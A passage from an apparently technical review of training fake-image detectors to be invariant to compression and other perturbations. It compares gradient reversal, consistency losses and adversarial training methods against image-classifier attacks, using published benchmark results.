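Both premises matter. If 80% of the fakes and 20% of the photographs were compressed, a feature that only separates real from fake would correctly predict compression 80% of the time, so gradient reversal would discourage it. A low L_view doesn't guarantee the other premise, identical features, because L_view compares only predictions.

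The converse is false, as the flipped-bit example from Fawkes and Evans showed. If JPEG compression swaps the feature values of fakes and photographs, the type head can perform at chance while the task head misclassifies every compressed image.

Labels on all views rule out this swap. If half of the views are compressed, the swap would make each value of the feature belong to a fake half the time. A head could then do no better than predict 50% for everything, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats per view. An extractor that separates fakes from photographs across both kinds of view can bring the loss close to zero.

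The features could get around this by including a bit that marks compression, which the task head could use to undo the swap. Its predictions would then be correct and agree across views, so L_task and L_view would both be low. But the type head would detect the bit, and the reversed gradient would push the extractor to remove it. Swaps within a class can persist under all four losses. For example, two fakes could exchange features under compression without changing any prediction. This is harmless for this detector but could matter to someone who reuses the features for another task.

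### The swap when compressed images have no labels

Domain adaptation is more vulnerable to class swapping because only one of the two groups has labels. Suppose only the clean images are labelled. A detector that classifies clean images correctly but swaps the classes on compressed ones has a low task loss, since that loss is computed only on clean images, and its domain classifier is at chance. A correct detector gets the same score, so the objective does not favour it over the one that swaps classes.

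*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example. A perfect rule exists for the original inputs, but once a transformation has aligned the two groups, every rule's error rates on them add up to 100%. A detector that was wrong on 2% of clean images would then be wrong on 98% of compressed ones. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) point out more generally, in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, that if the two groups of inputs don't overlap, an extractor with enough capacity can rearrange the unlabelled images arbitrarily to match the labelled ones. In their experiments, closely matched features and a low error on labelled images didn't guarantee high accuracy on unlabelled ones.

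Matching can make a classifier less accurate than random guessing. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a case where this happens, although training on the labelled group alone would have produced a classifier that worked on both groups. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) puts the accuracy in such a case at 20% or less. Unequal class proportions are enough to produce that figure. If 90% of clean images and 10% of compressed images are fakes, a head that classifies every clean image correctly labels 90% of them fake. With matched features, it also labels 90% of the compressed images fake. At best, it is right about the 10% that are fakes and the 10% it labels real, so its accuracy on compressed images is 20%.

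A consistency loss can prevent the swap, but only if it connects the two groups. For a fake with a clean and a compressed view, swapped features might give predictions of 0.99 and 0.01, and L_view would be very large. An image that was already compressed when collected has no clean view. The program can perturb it further and make those copies agree, but they can agree on the wrong answer if the features of all compressed fakes lie among those of the photographs. Shu and colleagues use this kind of consistency loss to make predictions stable under small changes to each image. They combine it with a loss that rewards confident predictions, which helps if images of the same class form clusters, but a swap of whole clusters would satisfy both losses. *Class Distribution Alignment for Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2020) adds a classification-consistency loss specifically to stop labels from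 flipping. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about unobservable quantities.

### What the domain classifier can add

If labels and paired views are available, gradient reversal is worth adding only if it removes differences that the consistency loss misses. Suppose one feature is 0 for every clean image and 0.001 for every compressed one. Even if the consistency loss compared the features themselves, the squared distance would be only one millionth. But a domain classifier could subtract 0.0005 from the feature and multiply by 10,000, which would give scores of −5 and +5 and identify every image correctly with 99.3% confidence.

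The gradients differ even more than the losses. For the compressed image, the squared distance has a gradient of 0.002 with respect to this feature. The reversed gradient, with λ at 0.5, is about 33, which is too large to be useful. With a learning rate of 0.001, one update applied directly to the features would move each by 0.033, so the clean and compressed features would move past each other and end up 66 times as far apart.

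Limiting the domain classifier's weights prevents this overshoot but also hides the shift. CAFRL's domain classifier uses spectral normalisation, which caps how much each layer can magnify a difference, usually at a factor of 1. Under that cap, features 0.001 apart would give scores no more than 0.001 apart, so the classifier's predictions would be practically at chance.

Such a small shift may not be worth removing. The task head could use it only with very large weights, which training is unlikely to produce if compression is unrelated to the label. The larger shifts in features that the head doesn't use are a better argument for gradient reversal. L_view can't remove these shifts because they don't affect the predictions. Removing them could help someone who later trains a different head on the features, but it won't necessarily make the current detector more accurate.

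Gradient reversal is also useful for images without paired views. An archive may record which platform an image came from but not hold the original, and nobody can film an old video again from another camera position. Training can mix both kinds of data in a batch, applying all four losses to images with several views and only L_task and L_type to the rest.

Perturbation and label are often related in such data. If most of the images from one platform are photographs, it is safer to match features within each label, using separate type heads for fakes and photographs. Without labels, the program has to choose the head from the detector's own predictions. Ouali, Bouvier and colleagues (2020), in *Target Consistency for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the danger of a wrong prediction with a picture of a pen that a classifier mistakes for a mug. The domain classifier for mugs then pulls the picture's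 features further into the mug region. If a consistency loss corrects the prediction first, the domain classifier for pens pulls them toward the pen region instead.

### The order and weights of the losses

The task loss and the domain heads can train at full weight from the first step, while λ_K and λ_S rise from zero on Ganin and Lempitsky's schedule. The consistency loss needs less delay. A two-class detector's early predictions are usually close to 50%, so the gap between a prediction and its target and the gradient are both small.

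CAFRL has a more elaborate schedule. For the first ten epochs, it trains on clean video with its main pretrained network (the backbone) frozen and both invariance losses off. The consistency weight is then 0.5 until epoch 25 and 0.3 afterwards, while λ rises towards 0.5 from epoch 11. PLADA, a detector for images compressed by social networks, also separates its training signals to some extent. To deal with conflicting gradients, it replaces an earlier method's gradient-correction module with individual guidance stages (*Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts*, 2025).

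There is little evidence that staging helps. On heavily compressed video, CAFRL's AUC was 3.66 points lower than that of a plain network with the same backbone. AUC is the chance, on a scale of 0 to 100, that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine video. Training CAFRL's components with the plain network's simpler recipe, which has neither invariance loss, raised the AUC by 3.96 points. Aliyev and Rustamov then undid five of the recipe changes one at a time, and only the backbone's learning rate had a clear effect. For anyone trying the combined objective, the learning rate is probably worth tuning before the schedule.

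Choosing the weights α, λ_K and λ_S on the test perturbations would make the test overstate how well the detector handles new ones. It is better to train on two of JPEG, blur and downsizing, measure accuracy on the third, and repeat until each has been left out once. With three values of α, three values of λ (used for both λ_K and λ_S) and three choices of omitted type, this takes 27 runs. The final detector can then be trained on all three types and tested on others, such as noise.

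When the test domain has no labels, developers sometimes choose a model by its accuracy on the labelled domain. Long, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this for product-review classifiers in *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, but their results suggest that accuracy on the labelled domain is a weak guide. When they used gradient reversal, accuracy on the unlabelled reviews kept falling during training, and they found it hard to minimise error on both domains at once.

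### The comparison that would test the combination

Testing the combined objective requires four versions of the same detector, trained with neither invariance loss, with L_view alone, with the reversed losses alone, and with both. All four need to train on the same views, with every view labeled. Otherwise, the version with neither loss would also lack augmentation, and any gain from augmentation would look like a gain from the invariance losses.

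It is easy to give every version equal compute, because each already processes m views per image for the task loss, the consistency targets reuse those predictions, and the domain heads are small. Equal tuning takes more care, because trying three values of each weight gives nine settings for the full method but only three for each version with only one of the two losses. The smaller versions should therefore get extra trials, for example with other learning rates.

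The interaction measures whether the losses help each other:

(both − reversal alone) − (consistency alone − neither)

If the four accuracies were 80% with neither loss, 82% with consistency alone, 81% with reversal alone and 83% with both, the interaction would be zero and the benefits would add up. If accuracy with both were 82% instead, the interaction would be −1 point, which would suggest that the benefits partly overlap.

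Measuring a small interaction takes many runs. If independent runs of the same version have a standard deviation of σ and each version has n runs, the standard error of the interaction is 2σ/√n. If σ is one point and each version has five runs, the standard error is 0.9 points. An interaction of half a point would need 64 runs of each version to reach twice its standard error. Using the same random seeds and test images for all four versions can reduce the noise.

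### Perturbations built from the domain classifier's gradient

Two published systems combine a domain classifier with a consistency loss but don't reverse the gradient. They use the classifier to create a perturbed view and train the main network to treat that view like the original.

Domain Confused Contrastive Learning (DCCL), which Long and colleagues developed for text, works as follows:

1. A domain classifier learns to tell which product category a review belongs to.
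2. The program computes the small change to the review's word vectors that confuses this classifier most.
3. A contrastive loss pulls the features of the original and changed versions together, and pushes apart the features of different reviews from the same category.
4. A symmetric KL loss makes the two predicted ratings agree.

The text encoder and the domain classifier both minimise the domain loss, which has a weight of 0.001. This pushes the encoder slightly towards making the category easier to recognise, which is the opposite of what gradient reversal does. Any domain confusion therefore has to come from the changed versions.

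Average accuracy over twelve transfers between product categories was 60.7% for a language model trained only on the labelled category, 61.6% with gradient reversal and 66.7% with DCCL. Accuracy also varied much more between runs with gradient reversal. However, the reversal was weak, because Long and colleagues replaced the 10 in the usual schedule for λ with values from 0.05 to 0.2, so λ never went above 0.1.

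Their ablation covers two of the transfers. With all the losses, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 70.2% from electronics to books, and from 55.9% to 64.9% from music to beauty products. The contrastive loss contributed most. The KL consistency loss, added last, improved accuracy by only about 0.1 points in each case. Training on the domain-confusing versions without the contrastive loss gained 2.6 and 3.1 points, close to half of the total gain in the first case and a third in the second, though Long and colleagues describe this gain as slight.

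*Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the identity of the video generator in FORGE, a detector of AI-generated video. A generator classifier learns which of ten systems made a clip. FORGE then looks for tokens, the vectors that represent small parts of the clip, that matter a lot for this classifier's output but little for the verdict of real or fake. It changes the top 10% of them in the direction that most alters the generator classifier's output. The detector trains on the original and changed clips with their labels, plus a symmetric KL loss with a weight of 0.1. With only two views, each view's leave-one-view target is the other view's prediction, so this loss is close to L_view for m = 2, though FORGE's published algorithm has no stop-gradient.

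The table gives results on 29 held-out sets of generated videos.

| Version | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean videos only | 85.6 | 89.1% |
| Random tokens changed, with consistency | 86.0 | 89.3% |
| Gradient reversal | 87.3 | 89.7% |
| Tokens chosen by generator relevance alone | 85.5 | 89.0% |
| FORGE without consistency | 90.1 | 91.9% |
| Full FORGE | 92.6 | 93.9% |

Training on well-chosen perturbed clips with their labels accounts for 4.5 of the 7 points gained in F1, and the consistency loss adds the other 2.5. A similar loss on randomly changed tokens helped little. The results for tokens chosen by generator relevance alone suggest a problem for gradient reversal too, since some of the features that identify a generator are also evidence that a video is fake. Zhou and colleagues report one figure for each version, without the spread over repeated runs.

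### Gaps in the published comparisons

None of these studies ran all four versions, so the table shows the closest equivalents. Zhou and colleagues' figure for consistency alone comes from randomly changed tokens. Ouali and colleagues' figures are average accuracies on five difficult transfers between picture styles, such as clip art and photographs.

| Study | Neither | Consistency alone | Reversal or similar alone | Both |
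|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouali and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| Long and colleagues | 60.7% | not reported | 61.6% | not reported |
| Zhou and colleagues (F1) | 85.6 | 86.0 | 87.3 | not reported |

Aliyev and Rustamov made the most careful test of gradient reversal alone. They chose their main comparisons in advance and used matching training recipes and three random seeds for each version. Restoring CAFRL's reversed loss changed the AUC on heavily compressed video by 0.87 points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084 after correction for multiple tests). But the reversed gradient reached only the part of the network that processes image frequencies, so the rest could still encode compression. The consistency loss was also off, so the experiment doesn't test the two losses together.

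Ouali and colleagues tested consistency together with adversarial domain losses. They argue that it works best with a separate domain classifier for each predicted class, because an ordinary one doesn't respond when an image's predicted class changes but its features barely move. They call the gains with other adversarial losses minimal, but in their results consistency added 3.8 points to an ordinary domain classifier and at most 2.2 to the class-level version. The class-level version still had the higher final accuracy, at 58.9%. Without a result for consistency alone, it is impossible to tell whether the 3.8-point gain depended on the domain classifier.

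## Use against adversarial attacks

Researchers tested consistency losses and domain classifiers as defences against adversarial attacks mainly between 2018 and 2021. Many of the gains they reported shrank or disappeared under stronger attacks.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout its own training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the objective as

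min over θ of Σ [max over δ of CE(p(x + δ), y)]

where θ stands for the network's weights, the sum runs over the training images, and every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The budget ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This allows the attacker to move each colour value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an image file. The method assumes that no change this small alters the correct label.

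A typical training step goes as follows:

1. The program starts from a random δ within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts δ back to the budget. It does this ten times.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss on the attacked image with respect to the weights, and updates them to lower the loss.

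The inner search in the first two steps is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Each of its ten rounds requires a backward pass, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

Optimised perturbations do far more damage than random ones of the same size. Suppose a network multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random changes of ±8/255 typically shift the total by 0.017. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by 0.96, about 55 times as much.

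The attacked view also depends on the image, its label and the current weights, so the attacked images change as the network trains, and a domain classifier has to keep adapting to them. Attacks have no compression type or blur width for the classifier to predict, so it only separates clean images from attacked ones.

The search for δ is approximate, so a better attack might succeed where a given one fails. Accuracy under a given attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst attack.

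### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a consistency loss to adversarial training. It compares the logits, which are the class scores before their conversion to probabilities:

L = CE on clean and attacked images + λ · ‖logits(x) − logits(x + δ)‖²

On ImageNet, adversarial training with the pairing loss had a reported accuracy under attack of 27.9%, compared with 3.9% without it. The attacks were designed to make the network output a particular wrong class, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most ten steps.

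Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran attacks of up to 1,000 steps on the released network. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and it output the attacker's chosen class 98.6% of the time. When the attacker could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% figure therefore remains untested, though there is little reason to trust it.

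Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that pairing sometimes made it lower close to the image and bumpier overall. PGD needed more steps to find a harmful perturbation, but such perturbations still existed.

This can mislead training as well as testing. Suppose the loss is low and flat across the attacker's budget except for a narrow peak covering 1% of it. PGD has no slope to follow unless it starts on the peak, which happens in 1% of random starts, so a hundred starts have a 63% chance of finding it. The consistency loss is close to zero on nearly every training attack, but that doesn't show that there are no harmful perturbations. Training a new attacker against each defended model, as Shah and colleagues did with language models, is a stronger test.

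Two training choices may also have contributed to the failure. Kannan and colleagues trained against attacks that aim for a particular wrong class rather than the highest possible loss. According to *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018), the classification loss for the network that Engstrom and colleagues tested used only clean images, so attacked images affected training only through the pairing loss.

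Mosbach and colleagues trained their own versions on CIFAR-10 and tested them at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table also includes logit squeezing, a low-compute alternative from the original paper that penalises large logits and uses no attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Default attack (10 steps) | Strong attack (400 steps, 100 starts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
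| Clean images, with pairing | 71.5% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Half attacked images | 73.8% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half attacked images, with pairing | 70.4% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| All attacked images | 65.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| All attacked images, with pairing | 65.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing ranks first under the default attack and last under the strong one. Pairing still helps in one of the two comparisons with adversarial training, so it may provide some robustness, but Mosbach and colleagues couldn't rule out that an even stronger attack would remove that gain. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% under the default attack to 3.6% under the strong one.

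### Adversarial Feature Desensitization

In 2021, Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, replaced the consistency loss with a domain classifier h. Let z be the features of a clean image and z′ those of its attacked copy. For each batch, their method (AFD) makes three updates:

1. The feature extractor and task head minimise cross-entropy on the clean images.
2. The domain classifier minimises ln(1 + exp(−h(z, y))) + ln(1 + exp(h(z′, y))), which teaches it to give clean features high scores and attacked features low ones.
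3. The extractor minimises ln(1 + exp(−h(z′, y))), which raises the scores of the attacked features.

The last loss is the swapped-label loss from the section on gradient reversal, so AFD needs no reversal layer. AFD applies this loss only to attacked images. A second version uses the losses of the Wasserstein GAN, an image-generation method, partly because their gradients don't vanish when the domain classifier becomes very accurate.

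AFD never trains its task head on attacked images, which would normally make it vulnerable to the class swap described earlier. But its domain classifier receives the correct label y, so the features of attacked dogs have to match those of clean dogs. If the features matched exactly within every class, the network would be equally accurate on clean and attacked images.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a consistency method that adds a KL loss between clean and attacked predictions to the cross-entropy on clean images. C&W is an attack that limits the overall size of the change to an image instead of the change to each pixel value. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and has become the standard test.

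| Training | Clean | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.92% | 40.07% | 40.27% | 36.14% |
| TRADES | 81.94% | 53.30% | 40.24% | 43.48% |
| AFD | 86.82% | 44.35% | 50.93% | 34.46% |
| AFD with Wasserstein losses | 85.95% | 59.38% | 62.43% | 37.33% |

Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version trails TRADES by six points, although Bashivan and colleagues describe it as consistently at the top on that dataset. Its accuracy is 22 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with drops of 10 points for TRADES and 4 for adversarial training. As with logit pairing, the most likely explanation is that PGD missed many harmful perturbations.

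AFD also fell well short of domain confusion. On an equal mix of clean and AutoAttack images, a domain classifier that labeled an image "clean" whenever the task head got its class right would be correct 74% of the time.

To test other attack types and strengths, Bashivan and colleagues ran nine attacks at a range of budgets and measured the area under each accuracy curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version of AFD scored 0.56 under PGD, against 0.32 for TRADES and 0.28 for adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the scores were 0.24, 0.25 and 0.22, respectively. TRADES also led under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, while AFD was slightly ahead on MNIST. The large gains on unseen attack types and strengths therefore depend on which attack is used.

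Adversarial Feature Desensitization (AFD) includes an experiment on MNIST that directly compares a domain classifier with a consistency loss. A network trained with a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked features reached a robust accuracy of only about 80% and handled unseen attacks poorly. This is some evidence for the domain classifier, but MNIST is the easiest of the paper's four datasets, and on harder ones TRADES, which uses a consistency loss on predictions, can do much better than AFD.

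### Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning

Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, added gradient reversal to adversarial training. Their objective (DIAL) is

L = CE(p(x), y) + λ · R − r · (domain loss on x and x′)

where x′ is the attacked image. In the version called DIAL-CE, R is the cross-entropy on x′. In DIAL-KL, it is the consistency loss KL(p(x′)‖p(x)). The reversal strength r rises gradually during training. Unlike AFD's, this domain classifier doesn't receive the image's label.

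DIAL-KL is therefore a two-view relative of the combined objective in the previous section. These are the results for a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.10% | 56.28% | 51.52% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.60% | 53.08% |
| DIAL-CE | 89.59% | 54.31% | 49.85% |
| DIAL-KL | 85.25% | 58.43% | 53.75% |

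DIAL-KL without its domain classifier is TRADES, so its 0.67-point gain over TRADES under AutoAttack comes from gradient reversal. The gain is small, but the standard deviation over three runs was below 0.2 points. When both methods also used AWP, which perturbs the network's weights during training, the gain was 0.61 points and DIAL reached 56.78%.

DIAL-KL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.25% to 51.00% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and from 24.12% to 25.87% on CIFAR-100. Both baselines were plain adversarial training, so some of the improvement probably comes from the consistency loss.

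Levi and colleagues also removed the reversed loss from each version and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD. Subtracting the gains they report gives something close to the four-way comparison proposed in the previous section:

| Loss on attacked images | Without reversal | With reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the label | 51.8% | 54.3% |
| Consistency with the clean prediction | 56.6% | 58.4% |

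The interaction is −0.6 points, so the two benefits are nearly additive. However, the consistency loss here replaces the label loss on attacked images rather than being added to it. The comparison also relies on PGD, which overstated AFD's advantage. The top-left version also trains on clean images, so it is not standard adversarial training, although Levi and colleagues call it that. Training on clean images probably explains why its accuracy is 4.5 points below that of adversarial training in the previous table.

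DIAL-CE did best in tests on unseen attacks, although it is the version that does worst under AutoAttack. When the Euclidean size of the change to each image was limited to 0.5, it classified 80.5% of images correctly, compared with 76.8% for adversarial training and 76.1% for DIAL-KL. But its lead over adversarial training was 4.5 points on clean images, so it lost slightly more accuracy to the attack. Its average lead on unseen corruptions, such as weather and blur, was 4.7 points, which is also about the same as its lead on clean images.

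### Robust overfitting

Any gain over adversarial training depends on when the baseline stopped training. Rice and colleagues found that the error rate under PGD on CIFAR-10 test images was 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but 51.4% at the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. On ImageNet the error rose further, from 62.7% to 85.5%. With early stopping, plain adversarial training roughly matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES.

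Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prevent this decline with a consistency loss between two attacked views. They augment each image in two random ways, attack both copies separately, and minimise

L = ½ [CE(p(v₁), y) + CE(p(v₂), y)] + λ · JS(p̂(v₁), p̂(v₂))

where v₁ and v₂ are the attacked copies and p̂ is a sharpened version of the prediction. Attacking the copies first turned out to be essential. Adding the consistency loss on the attacked copies raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 55.2% to 56.4%, whereas the same loss on the copies before the attack lowered it to 53.1%.

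The full method nearly eliminated robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.6% at the best checkpoint to 40.4% at the end of training for the adversarial training baseline, and from 49.1% to 48.6% for the full method. Most of this improvement comes from augmentation. The baseline used only crops and flips, while the full method used AutoAugment, which applies a much more varied set of changes. Switching to AutoAugment raised accuracy under PGD at the end of training from 44.9% to 55.2%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 56.4%.

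Early stopping removes most of the remaining advantage. Across the eight comparisons, the full method's best checkpoints scored between 0.3 points lower and 2.8 points higher than the baselines' best checkpoints under AutoAttack. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) also reports that a consistency loss reduced the gap between training and test robustness.

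Tack and colleagues report large gains against unseen attacks, but their results also raise doubts about those that Levi and colleagues report for DIAL. With the sum of all changes to an image limited to 7.84, Tack and colleagues measured an accuracy of 46.0% for adversarial training and 58.7% for their method. Levi and colleagues measured 79.9% for adversarial training at the same limit. They used a larger network and its best checkpoint, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points. Their attack, which ran for 20 steps instead of 100, was probably too weak.

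### Later tests and current results

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, reran Tack and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. At the best checkpoint, it reached 47.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.7% for plain adversarial training. The gain was about half a percentage point on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

They also compared the logits of clean and attacked images in an adversarially trained network. On average, the logits changed less when the network misclassified the attacked image than when it classified it correctly. This is possible because the effect of a change depends on its size relative to the correct class's lead. A shift of 1 reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 3. The misclassified group also includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack, which may contribute to the difference.

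Wang and Liu conclude that training can enforce too much consistency. Their alternative lets the logits change but penalises uneven change, by comparing the shift over the first half of the perturbation with the shift over the second half. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 48.0% for adversarial training, and from 47.7% to 49.0% when added to Tack and colleagues' method. They did not compare it with AFD or DIAL.

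The best results are now far higher than DIAL's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 75.28% of attacked images and 93.6% of clean ones. DIAL reached 56.78% on attacked images at almost the same perturbation budget, but the RobustBench model is a much larger network, so the gap doesn't measure the value of gradient reversal. Adding DIAL's domain classifier to a current training recipe would be a fairer test.

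Defended models still misclassify many attacked images. The average robust accuracy in Bunzel's survey was 53.4% on CIFAR-10, 32.1% on CIFAR-100 and 46.7% on ImageNet, where the budget was only 4/255. On CIFAR-10, the defended models were also about 7.6 points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

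## Whether the invariance is real and extends to new perturbations

Three measurements show whether the training worked: how well a new classifier can identify the perturbation from the features, how much a perturbation changes an image's features and predictions, and how accurate the detector is on perturbations not used in its training. A good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another. For example, a classifier might identify compression perfectly from the detector's features even though compression never changes the detector's predictions, because its head doesn't use that information. A detector with constant features would pass the first two tests but make the same prediction for every image.

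### Probes on frozen features

A domain classifier may perform at chance only because it is too weak or can't keep up with the changing features. A probe avoids the second problem because it is a new classifier trained on frozen features.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how far a probe's accuracy can exceed the domain classifier's. They trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user, and used gradient reversal to remove information about the author. Both values of each attribute were equally common, so chance was 50%. In the sentiment experiment, the domain classifier's accuracy at predicting race had fallen to 49.0%, but a probe with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test messages, the standard error is about half a point,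 so sampling error can't explain the gap. On messages not used in the adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%.

| Task | Attribute | Probe without reversal | Probe after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The domain classifier's accuracy was close to 50% in every row. Gradient reversal removed some information about race but barely changed how well a probe could recover gender or age. Memorisation of the training messages doesn't explain this, because probes also beat chance on features from the training set.

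Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger domain classifiers, higher values of λ and several domain classifiers at once. Five classifiers lowered the probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network couldn't learn the main task. No setting worked best everywhere, and none removed an attribute completely. Compression may be easier or harder to remove from images than race is from text, but the same check is necessary.

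For a detector of generated images, the check could go as follows:

1. Freeze the extractor and compute features for new images. Keep all views of one image in the same split of the data.
2. Use equal numbers of views for every perturbation type, including "clean", and the same share of fakes within each type. Otherwise, a probe could predict the type by recognising fakes.
3. Train probes of several sizes, such as a linear one, one with a hidden layer of 300 units and one with two layers of 1,000. Use separate validation images to decide when to stop.
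4. Record each probe's accuracy and cross-entropy on test images. The chance-level loss minus the cross-entropy estimates a lower bound on the mutual information.
5. Repeat the procedure with an extractor that trained on the same views without gradient reversal, and with probes for strength within each type.

Testing probes of different sizes matters because a small probe can miss information that a larger one finds, just as a linear domain classifier can, and a large probe can overfit and do worse on the test images. With four perturbation types and 2,000 test views, the standard error around the chance level of 25% is about one point, so an accuracy of 26% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

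The Dependency Degree of Wei and colleagues summarises a probe of this kind.

### Distances between paired views

Probes compare groups of images. To find out what happens to individual images, one has to compare each with its own perturbed copy. For predictions, the flip probability and the KL divergence do this directly. Feature distances need a reference, because they grow if the extractor merely multiplies all its features by ten. Benelmostafa and Baroud (2026), in *Rethinking Feature Perturbation in Single-Source Domain Generalization*, divide by the size of the clean features:

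relative displacement = ‖f(T(x)) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

This can make an important change look small. Suppose a fake has the features (100, 1), a photograph has (100, −1), and compression changes the fake's features to (100, −1). The relative displacement is only 2%, but the compressed fake now has the same features as the photograph.

Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *PICA-WAM*, use a better reference. Their networks control robots and aren't classifiers. Each receives camera images and an instruction, and predicts both future video and the robot's movements. A simulator renders the same situation with and without a visual perturbation, and the measure is

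sensitivity = feature distance between the two renderings / feature distance between two different unperturbed situations

A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the features as much as a real change in the situation does. In the example of the fake and the photograph, the equivalent ratio is 1.

Zou and colleagues compared three versions of one network. The first trained on clean video and the second on perturbed video. The third added a cosine consistency loss, which pulls features of the perturbed view towards those that a slowly updated copy of the network computes from the clean view. In the table, the "seen" perturbations are Gaussian blur, motion blur, zoom blur and fog. The "unseen" ones are glass blur and changes in lighting, background and camera position. The table gives sensitivity for the part of the network that generates movements. Drift is the distance between the points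 that the robot's arm reaches when it acts on the clean view and on the perturbed view.

| Training | Sensitivity, seen | Sensitivity, unseen | Drift, seen | Drift, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean video | 0.407 | 0.486 | 16.1 mm | 16.4 mm |
| Augmentation | 0.146 | 0.189 | 9.4 mm | 11.2 mm |
| Augmentation and consistency | 0.057 | 0.075 | 5.5 mm | 6.2 mm |

Compared with augmentation alone, the consistency loss cut sensitivity by about 60% for both trained and unseen perturbations. One of the four unseen types, glass blur, resembles the trained blurs, but it is unlikely to account for such a large reduction on its own.

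In the part of the network that predicts video, augmentation made earlier layers less sensitive to unseen perturbations but layers 21 to 25 more sensitive. To test whether this affected the robot's predicted movements, Zou and colleagues copied those layers' features from the perturbed view into the computation for the clean one. This shifted the movements 84% as much in the network trained with augmentation as in the one trained on clean video, compared with 35% after consistency training.

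Success rates improved much less than sensitivity. On simulated tasks with changes to the visual scene, the average success rate was 69.6% for the network trained on clean video, 79.0% with augmentation, and 83.1% with augmentation and the consistency loss. A version that aligned the network with its slowly updated copy but gave both the same image reached 81.3%, so pairing clean with perturbed views accounts for only 1.8 of the 4.1 points gained over augmentation. When the background changed, which was an unseen perturbation, the version without this pairing did slightly better, at 80.0% against 79.3%.

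### Leaving out types and strengths

To test accuracy on new perturbation types, one can leave out each type in turn. With JPEG compression, blur, downsizing and noise, this means training four detectors on three types each and testing each detector on the fourth. Blur and downsizing both remove fine detail, so training on one partly prepares a detector for the other. A further test that leaves out both is therefore worth running.

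The omitted type must not influence the choice of λ, the learning rate or the stopping point. If accuracy on an omitted type determines the loss weights, as suggested for tuning the combined objective, that type is no longer unseen. Tuning should instead use only the three remaining types, omitting each in turn. With nine combinations of weights, that takes 4 × 3 × 9 = 108 runs, plus four to train the final detectors.

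The detector needs to be tested at perturbation strengths left out of training, both inside the training range and beyond it. For example, it could train at JPEG qualities 90, 70 and 30 and be tested at 50 and 10. Both kinds of test also need a control detector trained on the same views with augmentation alone.

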